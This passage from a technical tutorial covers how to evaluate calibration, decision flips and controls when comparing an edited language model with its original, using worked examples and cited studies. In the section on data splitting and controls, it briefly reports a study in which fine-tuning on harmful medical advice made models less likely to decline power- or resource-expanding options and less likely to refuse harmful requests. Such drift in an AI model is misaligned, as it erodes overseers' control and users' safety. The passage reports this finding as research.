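ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same 86 rain forecasts for Niamey with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three diagrams looked very different. The 10-bin diagram had an upward spike at a prediction of about 0.25, which they treat as an artefact of a bin with few forecasts.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel if they fall in the same bin. For example, the edit that distorts only the middle of the range has a class-probability ECE of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.040 when each prediction has its own bin. Sorting the inputs by prediction and dividing them into five bins of 200 puts the 100 inputs at 0.8 and the 100 at 0.2 in the middle bin. That bin's average prediction and observed frequency are both 0.5, and the other bins are calibrated, so ECE falls to 0.

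ECE is biased upwards in small samples. The observed frequency in a bin differs from the true one by chance, and because ECE uses absolute values, these differences don't cancel out. If the labels in the running example were random draws with the stated probabilities, the original classifier would be perfectly calibrated, but its average ECE would still be about 0.017 with 1,000 inputs and about 0.05 with 100.

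Subtracting the original model's ECE from the edited model's does not remove this bias. After the scaling edit, the gaps are large compared with the noise, so chance rarely changes their sign and the average ECE stays at 0.089. With 1,000 inputs, the measured increase would therefore average 0.072 instead of the true 0.089. An evaluator can estimate the bias by drawing labels from the predictions, as for a consistency band, and averaging the ECEs. That average is a useful reference, but subtracting it from a badly calibrated model's ECE overcorrects.

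### Better estimators

**Equal-mass binning** sorts the predictions and splits them into groups of equal size. This avoids bins with very few inputs, but when most predictions are near 0 or 1, one wide bin may cover the middle of the range, as in the cancellation example, so it is worth repeating the calculation with two or three times as many bins. If each model has its own bins, the points on the two curves don't correspond, so the evaluator should compare each curve with the diagonal rather than with each other.

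**Debiased estimators.** The bias has a simple correction if the gaps are squared. In each bin, compute

(ȳ_k − p̄_k)² − ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k)/(n_k − 1),

and average over bins, weighted by size. The subtracted term estimates how much the squared gap grows through chance alone. For the 100 inputs at 0.692, the squared gap is 0.0085 and the correction is 0.0024, leaving 0.0061. If all predictions within a bin are equal, the result is an unbiased estimate of the calibration loss under the Brier score. It can be negative for a well-calibrated model, and replacing negative values with zero would bring some of the bias back. The correction does nothing about cancellation within wide bins.

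**CORP diagrams.** Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to choose the bins. Their CORP diagram plots the fitted frequencies against the original forecasts, and each horizontal segment is a bin. For the European weather model's rain forecasts at Niamey, one segment covers forecasts from 40% to 81%, with an observed frequency of 48%. The 40% forecasts were therefore too low and the 81% forecasts far too high, and the data don't show that rain was more common after the higher forecasts.

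The method has no bin count to choose, so two people with the same data get the same diagram. In simulations, its 90% bands had about the right coverage or were slightly too wide. The method assumes that the true frequency never falls as the prediction rises. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points out that the diagram has a flat segment where the frequency does fall. If an edit reversed every logit, the whole curve would be flat, but an ordinary binned plot would slope downwards, so drawing both plots is useful after a strong edit.

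**Smooth calibration error.** Błasiok and Nakkiran replace bins with a weighted average. At each point t between 0 and 1, compute

r(t) = (1/N) Σ_i K(t, p_i)·(y_i − p_i),

where p_i and y_i are the prediction and label for input i. The weight K is a Gaussian curve around p_i with standard deviation σ, and any part of it that would fall outside the range from 0 to 1 reflects back inside. The smooth calibration error is the area under |r(t)|. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the σ that equals the resulting error, so a badly calibrated model gets more smoothing.

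Unlike binned ECE, the smooth calibration error changes only slightly when the predictions change slightly. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for every input and half the inputs are positive. An edit raises the prediction to 0.501 for the positives and lowers it to 0.499 for the negatives. With a bin edge at 0.5, ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, although the edit has slightly improved the Brier score and made every decision correct. The smooth calibration error rises only to about 0.02. In the running example, it is about 0.088 after the scaling edit and 0.040 for the distortion in the middle, which the five equal-mass bins missed. It is still 0 after the clamping edit, so a better estimator of calibration doesn't solve the problem of lost information.

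The same weights can produce a smooth curve when used to average the labels of inputs with predictions near t. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) drew one with σ = 0.1 and found that it mostly agreed with the binned version. Błasiok and Nakkiran show the number of predictions by the thickness of the curve. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) plots this number separately and adds a measure of sharpness, roughly how informative the predictions are. Two recalibration methods were much harder to compare without sharpness, which suggests that including it would also help with edits that merge predictions.

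Smoothing by a fixed amount of probability obscures differences between extreme predictions, such as 0.9 and 0.99, which are close in probability but 2.4 apart in logits. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) instead adds random noise with a spread of σ to the logits before measuring calibration. With n inputs, its bound on the estimation error is proportional to 1/√(nσ), so halving σ requires twice as much data for the same bound. This method suits edits that act on logits, but the evaluator has to choose σ.

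### Highly accurate classifiers and the balanced Brier score

In their ACL paper *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) argue that ECE and the Brier score make accurate models look better calibrated than they are. They fine-tuned small and large language models to classify texts and compared them with logistic regression, a much simpler method that usually gives well-calibrated probabilities. The language models classified texts better but were markedly overconfident, yet ECE and the Brier score sometimes made them look better calibrated than logistic regression. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to the many correct predictions, which outweigh the confident errors.

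For example, suppose a classifier always has a confidence of 0.99 and is right on 980 of 1,000 inputs. It makes 20 errors, but if it were calibrated, it would make 10 on average and 20 or more less than 1% of the time. Yet its ECE is only 0.01, below the 0.017 that the perfectly calibrated classifier in the running example would get on average from sampling noise. Its Brier score of 0.020 is also far better than that classifier's 0.120.

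Fonseca and colleagues propose a balanced Brier score, which balances the contributions of correct and incorrect predictions within each confidence bin. The language models look substantially worse calibrated on this score, consistent with their calibration curves.

If balancing means giving the correct and incorrect predictions in a bin equal total weight, the balanced score has a serious problem. When a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.9, it is wrong 10% of the time, and its confidence in those errors is necessarily 0.9, so high confidence in errors is not by itself evidence of miscalibration. With this weighting, and each bin counted by its size, the versions of the running example would score as follows.

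| Version | ECE | Brier score | Balanced Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.120 | 0.380 |
| Scaling edit | 0.089 | 0.128 | 0.448 |
| Clamping edit | 0 | 0.134 | 0.366 |
| Every logit halved | 0.130 | 0.138 | 0.301 |

The balanced score detects the scaling edit, but it also ranks the clamped classifier and the underconfident one above the original. It is not proper, because within each bin the best confidence to report is always 0.5. A less distorting way to expose confident errors is to count the errors made above some confidence, such as 0.95, and compare the count with the number the model's probabilities imply.

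Concern about such errors is still reasonable. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* found that models with similar ECE can differ greatly on a score based on the decisions their confidence would support, because some make highly overconfident errors. Fine-tuning may contribute to the problem. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne reports that fine-tuning greatly improved decisions when little data was available, but that overfitting made the probabilities suboptimal. Adding a recalibration stage improved both the decisions and the probabilities.

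Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that differences in accuracy confound comparisons of language models by ECE or the Brier score. This matters less for edits that leave accuracy unchanged, like both edits in the running example. If an edit changes accuracy, part of the change in ECE may be due to the change in accuracy. The device model's confidence is constant, so its ECE could hardly change for any other reason.

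### Calibrated models that rely on shortcuts

A model with a perfect calibration curve may still use a decision rule that fails on other data. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) studied whether pretrained language models with lower calibration error also had more reliable decision rules. They looked for shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in one dataset but don't generalize. The models that seemed better calibrated relied more on shortcuts. They conclude that a low expected calibration error (ECE) is not enough to call a model reliable.

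A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on one dataset because of a feature that doesn't predict the outcome elsewhere. Suppose half the X-rays in a dataset carry a certain hospital's mark, and 90% of the marked ones and 10% of the unmarked ones show a disease. A classifier that uses only the mark, predicting 0.9 for marked X-rays and 0.1 for unmarked ones, is perfectly calibrated on this dataset. At a new hospital, where half of the patients have the disease regardless of the mark, its ECE is 0.4.

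Now suppose an intervention erases the mark from the representation and the classifier predicts 0.5 for everyone.

| Test set | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| New hospital | 0.4 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

On the original data, the edit leaves ECE unchanged but worsens the Brier score, because the classifier has lost a useful predictor. The benefit appears only on data from the new hospital. Researchers who edit a model to remove a shortcut should therefore draw its calibration curve on data where the shortcut fails, as well as on ordinary test data.

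Recalibration can make a model's calibration curve look good without removing a shortcut the model relies on. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small decision models on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share many words but often don't have the relationship the overlap suggests. For the smallest version of one model, Tev1-0.8B, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.213 to 0.042 but left every answer the same, including those the model got wrong by relying on word overlap.

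The models differ more clearly in their Brier scores on the same tests. After temperature scaling, Gemma4-8B had an ECE of 0.048 and a Brier score of 0.282 on HANS. Clef-27B, without recalibration, had a similar ECE of 0.032 but a Brier score of 0.101, and it answered 94% of the questions correctly.

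## Changes near the decision boundary

Calibration curves and full proper scores cover all predictions from 0 to 1, but an edit changes a decision only if it moves a prediction across the threshold at which someone acts. A user who knows roughly where that threshold lies cares most about the predictions near it. An evaluator who has labels can restrict a proper score to the relevant thresholds. Comparing the edited model's outputs with the original's requires no labels and shows how many decisions changed and how many nearly changed.

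### Restricting a proper score to a band

The Brier score adds up the losses of people with every threshold between 0 and 1. In their critique of how researchers evaluate binary classifiers, Flores and colleagues derive a version that counts only the thresholds between a and b:

1. Clip the predictions to the band, so that values below a become a and values above b become b.
2. Compute the Brier score of the clipped predictions.
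3. Clip the labels in the same way (0 becomes a and 1 becomes b), treat them as predictions, and subtract their Brier score.
4. Divide by 2(b − a).

The result is the average loss over the thresholds in the band. For a positive input with a prediction p inside the band, steps 2 and 3 give (1 − p)² − (1 − b)². This is twice the integral from p to b of 1 − t, the loss from a false negative at threshold t. The printed theorem omits the 2 in step 4, although its proof includes it, so the printed formula gives twice the correct value. The error doesn't affect which model scores better.

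The log loss version uses log loss in steps 2 and 3 and divides by the width of the band in logits. It averages evenly over logits instead of probabilities. (Here the printed formula has the wrong sign.)

Flores and colleagues tried both scores on models that predict breast cancer risk. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, depending on the guideline. They compared two logistic regressions and two versions of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. One XGBoost version used an internal threshold of 2% during training. Its ordinary Brier score was much worse than the other three models' (0.0415 against 0.0263), and so was its log loss (0.193 against about 0.155). But over the band from 1.66% to 3%, it had the best scores, about 18% lower on the Brier version and 20% lower on the log loss version.

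The evaluator should choose the band before seeing the results, because the choice can reverse a ranking. Flores and colleagues suggest setting the lower limit where the harm of acting would outweigh any realistic benefit, and the upper limit where nobody would demand more certainty before acting. The choice of positive class also matters. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) shows that a proper loss treats the two classes alike only if its weights are symmetric around 0.5. A band from 0.4 to 0.6 meets this condition, unlike one from 1.66% to 3%.

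In the running example, the average loss over the band from 0.4 to 0.6 is the same for the original classifier and both edited versions. In all three, clipping to this band turns every prediction above the boundary into 0.6 and every prediction below it into 0.4. The Brier score is 0.192 for the clipped predictions and 0.160 for the clipped labels, and dividing the difference by 0.4 gives an average loss of 0.080. In the band from 0.6 to 0.9, the average loss is 0.065 for the original, 0.066 after the scaling edit and 0.077 after the clamping edit. From 0.9 to 0.99, the scaling edit raises it from 0.028 to 0.045, and the clamping edit leaves it unchanged.

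### What the band leaves out

Flores and colleagues prove that a band-restricted score is proper but not strictly proper, for the same reason as clipped log loss. If an input's true probability is 0.7 and the band ends at 0.6, clipping gives forecasts of 0.61, 0.7 and 0.999 the same expected score. An edit can therefore make a model extremely overconfident outside the band without worsening its expected score.

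A small weight outside the band solves this problem, because a rule with some weight on every interval of thresholds is strictly proper. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting penalty for a wrong forecast. If the true probability is q and the weight at threshold t is w(t), the derivative of the expected loss at a forecast p is (p − q)·w(p). If w is at least m everywhere, integrating from q to p shows that the expected loss is at least (m/2)(p − q)² higher for a forecast of p than for a forecast of q. The paper is a single-author preprint written with AI assistance and without peer review, but this step is easy to check by hand.

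For instance, an evaluator could use a weight of 2 between 0.4 and 0.6 and a weight of 0.2 elsewhere. Both edits in the running example act only outside this band, so this score rises by a tenth of the change in the Brier score, 0.0008 for the scaling edit and 0.0014 for the clamping edit.

The ordinary Brier score isn't proper when computed only on inputs whose predictions fall inside the band, because moving a prediction out of the band removes its loss. If the true probability is 0.5, a forecast of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25, while a forecast of 0.7 falls outside the band and isn't scored. Sharma warns more generally against multiplying the Brier score by a weight that depends on the prediction. Selecting inputs by the *original* model's predictions avoids this problem, since the edit can't affect which inputs are scored.

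### Comparing outputs without labels

Evaluators often have far more unlabelled inputs than labelled ones. They can run the original and edited models on the unlabelled inputs and plot a histogram of each model's margins. For the edited model, it helps to use a signed margin, which is the logit of the class the original model chose minus the highest logit among the other classes. A negative value means the prediction flipped, and a small positive value means it nearly flipped.

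In the running example, the original classifier has 200 inputs with a margin of 0.41 logits and 800 with a margin of 2.20. The scaling edit doubles these margins to 0.81 and 4.39, and the clamping edit gives every input a margin of 1.66. A later disturbance of 1 logit towards the boundary would flip the 200 low-margin decisions in both the original and scaled classifiers, but none in the clamped one.

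A histogram of margins can hide movement, because it stays the same when two inputs exchange margins. A scatter plot of edited against original margins shows the exchange. Low-precision arithmetic causes a separate problem by creating exact ties between tokens. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that logits in a common 16-bit format fall on a grid with steps of 0.0625 to 0.25, so the two leading tokens tied exactly at a median of 1.16% of positions. When the change to the model was very small, these ties caused most of the flips. Running the output layer at 32-bit precision removes most of this artefact.

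Besides the flip rate, two averages summarize the comparison. For class probabilities p_k before the edit and p′_k after it, they are the averages over inputs of

total variation = ½ Σ_k |p_k − p′_k| and KL divergence = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k/p′_k).

With two classes, total variation is simply the distance the probability moved.

Besides quantizing models, Dutta and colleagues removed more and more of the final layers of Llama 2 13B. Accuracy on MMLU changed little at first, but the number of flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed.

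### How much movement a flip requires

Felicio proves that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the original probability margin. Let i be the original model's top class and j the edited model's. The margin δ is the gap between p_i and the runner-up, so it is at most p_i − p_j. Since the edited model prefers j, p′_j is at least p′_i, and therefore

δ ≤ p_i − p_j ≤ (p_i − p′_i) + (p′_j − p_j).

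The first bracket is the probability lost by class i, and the second is the probability gained by class j. Total variation equals the total loss across classes whose probability fell, which is also the total gain across classes whose probability rose. Neither bracket can exceed it, so δ is at most twice the total variation.

In the running example, the inputs at 0.9 and 0.1 have a margin of 0.8 and need a total variation of 0.4 to flip. Those at 0.6 and 0.4 have a margin of 0.2 and need 0.1. The scaling edit moves the first group by 0.088 and the second by 0.092, so the lemma alone rules out any flips. The clamping edit moves the second group by 0.24, which is more than 0.1, but it moves them away from the boundary, so none of them flip.

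The lemma also limits the overall flip rate to at most F(h) + 2·TV/h for any h above 0, where F(h) is the share of inputs with a margin below h and TV is the average total variation. An input with a margin of at least h can flip only if its total variation is at least h/2, and by Markov's inequality this is true of at most a share 2·TV/h of inputs. The limit is loose. For the clamping edit, the lowest limit is 44% (at h = 0.8), although no inputs flip. In Felicio's study, the models' flip rates were a median of 16% of the limit.

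### Why margins move in first order and KL in second

If an edit adds a small amount ε to a two-class logit z, the logit margin changes by ε. The probability p changes by about p(1 − p)ε, so total variation is also proportional to ε.

For KL divergence, let A(z) = ln(1 + e^z). The log-probability of outcome y is yz − A(z), and the average of y under the original model is p. The KL divergence from the original to the edited prediction is therefore

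A(z + ε) − A(z) − pε.

The derivative of A is p, so the terms linear in ε cancel, leaving about ½p(1 − p)ε². KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and can't be negative, so it has a minimum at ε = 0, and its slope there is zero. With many classes, the same argument gives half the variance of the logit changes, computed under the original probabilities.

For an input with a predicted probability of 0.6, adding 0.1 to the logit gives a total variation of 0.024 and a KL divergence of 0.0012. Adding 0.2 instead roughly doubles the total variation, to 0.047, but roughly quadruples the KL divergence, to 0.0047.

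Flips also grow in proportion to ε. Suppose logit margins have density ρ near zero, so a share ρg of inputs has a margin below a small value g. Suppose also that an edit moves margins by an average distance D, regardless of their size and as often towards the boundary as away from it. The edit then flips a share ρD/2 of the inputs. Since D is proportional to ε and KL divergence is proportional to ε², flips grow as the square root of KL divergence.

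A loss at one threshold and a smooth proper score differ in the same way. Sharma considers an input whose true probability is h below the threshold and whose forecast is h above it. Acting on the forecast instead of the true probability increases the loss at that threshold by h. But if a proper score has weights of at most M near the threshold, the forecast's excess loss is at most 2Mh². With a threshold of 0.5 and h = 0.01, the loss at the threshold rises by 0.01, while the Brier score rises by 0.0004.

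### How divergence translated into flips in 802 models

Felicio tested these relations on 802 altered copies of 19 open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Of the nine families of methods used to alter the models, three quantized the weights, three set some weights to zero (pruning), and the others compressed the stored attention data, removed layers, or added random noise to the weights. Felicio ran the original and altered models on the same text, drawn from five collections that included maths problems, exam questions and Wikipedia articles, and compared their next-token probabilities at every position.

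The flip rate was close to the average total variation, without scaling by a fitted constant. Their ratio had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. When the average total variation was 0.04, for example, about 4% of the top-ranked tokens changed.

For a given model and text collection, flips grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence, with fitted exponents between 0.46 and 0.58. All nine families stayed within 5.5% of the same curve on average. But the number of flips per unit of square-root KL ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across combinations of model and text.

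Most of this variation comes from averaging. Suppose every token in one text has a KL divergence of 0.0004, while in another text one token in 100 has a divergence of 0.04 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.0004. But the square root of the divergence averages 0.02 in the first text and only 0.002 in the second, where it is 0.2 at one token in 100 and zero at the rest. If the chance of a flip at each token is proportional to this square root, the second text has a tenth as many flips. Maths problems resemble the second text, because the models were nearly certain of most tokens and a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence. Total variation is proportional to ε at each token, so averaging doesn't distort it in this way.

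Felicio then took pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often a measure gave the lower divergence to the model with more flips.

| Pairs compared | Misordered by KL divergence | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text collection | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different text collections | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Across models and text collections | 10.8% | 1.3% |

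KL divergence is therefore reliable for ranking several edits of one model on one dataset, but less reliable for comparing numbers from different reports. Consistent with this, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL divergence and flips on MMLU alone. Even on one dataset, a reduction in KL divergence may not bring a proportional reduction in flips. Felicio found that models trained to tolerate 4-bit weights had 0.29 to 0.57 times the KL divergence of ordinary 4-bit models, but 0.55 to 0.77 times the flip rate.

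Felicio also published two sets of predictions before collecting the data. On computer code, which the main study did not include, the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested, while each of three predictions about KL failed for at least half of them. With three new models, the ratio stayed within the expected range for 37 of 38 compressed versions that used real low-precision software or released weights. The prediction held less well in the simulated tests, where one model's median on code fell to 0.91.

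The ratio was also useful in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens and a large one keeps those it would have chosen. Total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%, while the errors from KL were 2.5% to 5.1% on maths problems and about 18% to 22% on code.

The 802 copies provide less evidence than 802 independent samples would, because they come from 54 combinations of model and text, many of which share a model. Apart from the two registered tests, Felicio designed the analyses as results came in. But the ratio also worked on new text and new models, so its success on the original sample is unlikely to be due to chance.

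### Testing the rule on directed edits

The ratio is close to one if margins are spread evenly near zero and the distance an input's logit moves doesn't depend on its margin. The definition of total variation alone doesn't guarantee this. For two classes, the total variation of an input with margin g is about p(1 − p) times the distance its logit moved. Under these assumptions, averaging p(1 − p) over the margins gives ρ/2, because p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic function, which rises from 1/2 to 1 as g goes from zero to infinity. Average total variation is then ρD/2, which is the flip rate derived above.

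Real language models differ from this case in two ways whose effects nearly cancel. Larger margins are rarer, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also change, which lowers it. Felicio simulated adding random noise to the original models' logits, matching the KL divergence of each compressed copy. The simulation predicted the ratio for each combination of model and text with a median error of about 3%, so the rule seems to work because compression changes logits much as random noise does.

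An edit to a representation usually has a direction, so it may not resemble noise. The table applies the rule to both edits in the running example, to a steering vector that adds 1 to every logit, and to the earlier case in which 100 of 1,000 inputs move from 0.51 to 0.49.

| Edit | KL divergence | Total variation | Flip rate | Flips per unit of total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 0.105 | 0.089 | 0 | 0 |
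| Clamping | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding 1 to every logit | 0.060 | 0.122 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Moving 100 inputs from 0.51 to 0.49 | 0.00008 | 0.002 | 10% | 50 |

Neither the scaling edit nor the clamping edit causes any flips, although a ratio of 1.05 would predict 93 and 101 respectively. The running example has no inputs very close to the boundary, which makes flips less likely, but adding such inputs would not produce any. The scaling edit moves each logit in proportion to its distance from zero, so inputs at the boundary stay where they are, and the clamping edit never changes a logit's sign. Both edits violate the assumption that an edit pushes inputs towards the boundary as often as away from it.

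The rule fits better when every logit shifts by the same small amount, as when a steering vector is added just before a linear output layer. The ratio is then the density of logits at zero divided by the average of p(1 − p), and it equals one if the logits are spread evenly around zero. Steering in an earlier layer may shift the logits unequally, because later layers can turn the same added vector into different changes for different inputs.

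Felicio did not test steering, erasure or activation patching, and warns that users must check the rule for fine-tuned models and adapters (small sets of added weights) instead of assuming it holds. Even among the methods tested, removing whole layers produced about 5% fewer flips than the others at the same KL divergence. Someone who can run both models should count the flips directly, as Felicio also recommends, and report total variation alongside them. For a directed edit, a ratio near zero suggests that the edit changed confidence without moving inputs across the boundary, while a ratio far above one suggests that it mainly moved inputs that were already close to the boundary.

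### Fidelity and correctness

The flip rate, total variation and KL divergence all measure how closely the modified model matches the original, which may itself be wrong. In Felicio's example of Gemma-3-4B on maths problems, two pruning methods produced the same KL divergence (0.10 nats) and nearly the same flip rate. But magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8 points.

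The flip rate was measured on single tokens in a fixed text, while accuracy was measured on whole answers that the models wrote. In a written solution, one changed token can alter everything after it, or make no difference if the new token is a synonym. Labels are therefore needed to tell whether the changes helped or hurt. Without labels, fidelity is most useful on inputs that the edit was not supposed to affect, where any change in the output is unintended.

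## Controls and error bars for a before-and-after comparison

Every measure so far compares an edited model with the original, but a difference between them can have causes other than the edit. The evaluator may have picked the edit's strength because that strength happened to look good on the test data, or may have run the two models on different software. A random disturbance of the same size might have done the same damage. The test inputs may have been unusual by chance. The evaluator starts ruling out these explanations before running either model on the test data.

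### Three sets of data

The evaluator needs inputs for three jobs, and no input should do more than one of them:

1. **Building the intervention**, such as computing a steering vector or fitting an eraser.
2. **Tuning**, which means choosing the strength and layer and fitting the recalibrations.
3. **Testing** both models, once, after fixing everything else.

Suppose an evaluator tries an edit at 20 strengths, none of which has a real effect, and reports the one with the best test score. If the 20 results were independent, the best would look about 1.9 standard errors better than the original on average. Neighbouring strengths give similar results, so the bias is usually smaller, but it always favours the edit. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the full evaluation set and acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.

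Choosing what to measure has the same effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned small open models on harmful medical advice and tested whether their behaviour changed on unrelated questions. Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour in a preliminary run, then kept the two with the clearest shifts and wrote new questions for them. One of the two was declining options that would expand the model's own resources or power. Aligned answers for this behaviour fell by about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run, but by 12 on the new questions.

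If the same tuning inputs are used both to fit the recalibrations and to choose the strength, the evaluator should fit on one half and compare strengths on the other. Related inputs should also stay in the same set, such as paraphrases of one question or, in knowledge editing, facts about the same subject. Anand excluded from the test facts every subject that appeared in the edited facts, and repeated the analysis with shared relations (such as "was born in") excluded too.

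### Comparable probabilities

Both models should receive the same prompts and run on the same software. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) ran one unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in nine ways on 500 questions. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, processing prompts in batches of 50 instead of one at a time changed the top token for 1.0% of questions, with an average total variation of 0.011. Switching between two implementations of attention changed the top token for 8.0%. Someone who runs the original model in a fast serving program and the edited model in a research library could easily mistake such differences for an effect of the edit.

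For longer texts, the two models should also predict each token from the same preceding text. *FACT* (2026), a paper on speculative decoding, compared two ways of running a model in bfloat16. The two agreed at 99% of 12,800 positions when given identical preceding text. Agreement fell to 79.9% when each continued from its own output, because one changed token changes the input for everything after it.

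Of the 128 disagreements with identical preceding text, about 92% occurred where the top two logits were exactly tied. Low precision also causes errors when the program converts logits to probabilities. In bfloat16, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, which gives an infinite log loss if the prediction is wrong. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, tested models that rank documents. For one model, the tie-breaking method could change a score by 25.6 points out of 100. Converting the logits to 32 bits just before the softmax cut this to 1.1 points. The conversion takes almost no extra compute, but it can't separate logits that are already equal.

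**Renormalising over the options.** A language model spreads some probability over tokens that are not among the permitted answers. Suppose it gives "True" 0.45 and "False" 0.05. Dividing by their sum gives "True" a probability of 0.9. An edit then lowers the two to 0.09 and 0.01, perhaps because the model now tends to refuse. The renormalised probability is still 0.9, but the log loss over the full vocabulary rises from 0.80 to 2.41 if "True" is correct. The two versions are related by

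full-vocabulary log loss = renormalised log loss − ln(total probability of the options),

so the evaluator can report both terms. The renormalised loss measures the choice between the answers, and the other term measures whether the model answers in the expected form at all. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, raised the options' total probability by listing them in the prompt and adding even one worked example.

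Each option's probability should include its variants. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of "red" and "Red", with and without a leading space. Some providers return only the 20 most likely tokens, so an option may be missing. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the leftover probability among the missing options, with a cap. This division is a guess, and log loss is sensitive to it. It is safer to give the missing option the probability of the twentieth token, which it can't exceed, and to report the resulting log loss over the full vocabulary as a minimum.

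**Length normalisation.** The probability of a multi-token answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to score low. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, lists three corrections. The first divides the answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, the second divides it by the number of characters, and the third subtracts the log-probability of the same answer without the question.

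Dividing an answer's log-probability by its length, or subtracting its log-probability without the question, is meant to help pick the best answer, but either correction can distort a proper score. If two options both have four tokens, dividing by length divides the log-odds between them by 4. This is the same as temperature scaling with T = 4, and it turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.63 without changing the choice. Subtracting the log-probability without the question can hide the effect of an edit that makes one answer more likely regardless of the question, because the increase appears in both terms and cancels.

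Another approach is to label the options with letters and score only the letter. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) compares this with several ways of scoring the answer text and finds that the results depend on the method. For proper scores, letters or uncorrected probabilities are the simplest choice. The evaluator should choose the method in advance and use the same one for both models.

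Reading probabilities directly also means testing the model without step-by-step reasoning, which can greatly change the result. When 75% of the fine-tuning answers were harmful, Kaplan found a drop of 30 points in aligned answers with reasoning switched off, compared with 1.2 points, which was within the noise, with it on.

### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
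| Intervention code running at zero strength | A bug, or a difference in software |
| Random change of matched size | Any change this large would have the same effect |
| Same procedure with scrambled labels or targets | The procedure causes the effect, whatever it is meant to teach |
| Random damage at several severities | The model simply got worse |
| Original model rescaled to the edited model's confidence | Only the overall level of confidence changed |
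| Several strengths, and the reversed direction | The result is peculiar to one setting |

With the intervention strength set to zero, the edited model should reproduce the original model's logits exactly. All nine of Wu and Xu's configurations reproduced their own logits when rerun on 25 prompts, so even a small discrepancy is worth investigating.

A random vector of the same length as a steering vector is a weak control. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d, or 0.036 for GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. If the steering vector is parallel to the output weights w, a random vector of equal length therefore moves the logit only about 4% as far. We would expect such a small change to have little effect, so finding none is little evidence of why the steering worked.

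Scrambling keeps more of the procedure intact. Yang and colleagues randomly assigned the training examples to the two groups, then computed a steering vector in the usual way. In the editing study, Anand trained the model to answer each fact with another fact's answer. With 100 edits under an aggressive setting of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the spread of the log-odds fell by about half whether the answers were intended or scrambled. Anand therefore treated that result as a side effect of fine-tuning and left it out of the main findings. With 1,000 edits, training on scrambled answers destroyed the model, so the comparison was no longer useful.

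Fine-tuning on harmless data is a similar control. In Kaplan's study, Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of harmful requests originally, 79% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, and 62% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Comparing only the first and last figures would blame the harmful content for the whole 25-point fall, when up to a third of it may come from fine-tuning as such. (With 35 requests, the fall from 87% to 79% could also be chance.)

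Testing random damage at several strengths lets the evaluator choose a control that harms the model about as much as the edit does, instead of one that changes it by the same amount. In Anand's study, random noise did slightly more damage than the MEMIT edits, leaving MMLU accuracy at 0.565 compared with 0.605. The noise moved the median log-odds by 1.25 and MEMIT moved it by 1.69, so most of MEMIT's shift was not specific to editing. But general damage doesn't explain why the MEMIT edits reduced the spread of the log-odds across facts much more than the noise did.

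To match confidence, the evaluator divides the original model's logits by the temperature that makes its average top-class confidence equal to the edited model's. This requires no labels. For the scaling edit in the running example, the temperature is 1/2, and the rescaled original matches the edited model exactly, so the edit changed only the level of confidence. The clamping edit leaves average confidence unchanged at 0.84, so the matching temperature is 1. The clamped model's log loss is still 0.045 nats higher than the original's, which a change in overall confidence can't explain.

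When an intervention is tested at several strengths, its effect should shrink towards zero as the strength does. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved results on tasks they were not aimed at. Reversing the direction removed or reversed these improvements, which is evidence that the gains depended on the direction rather than on small disturbances in general.

### Why pairing matters

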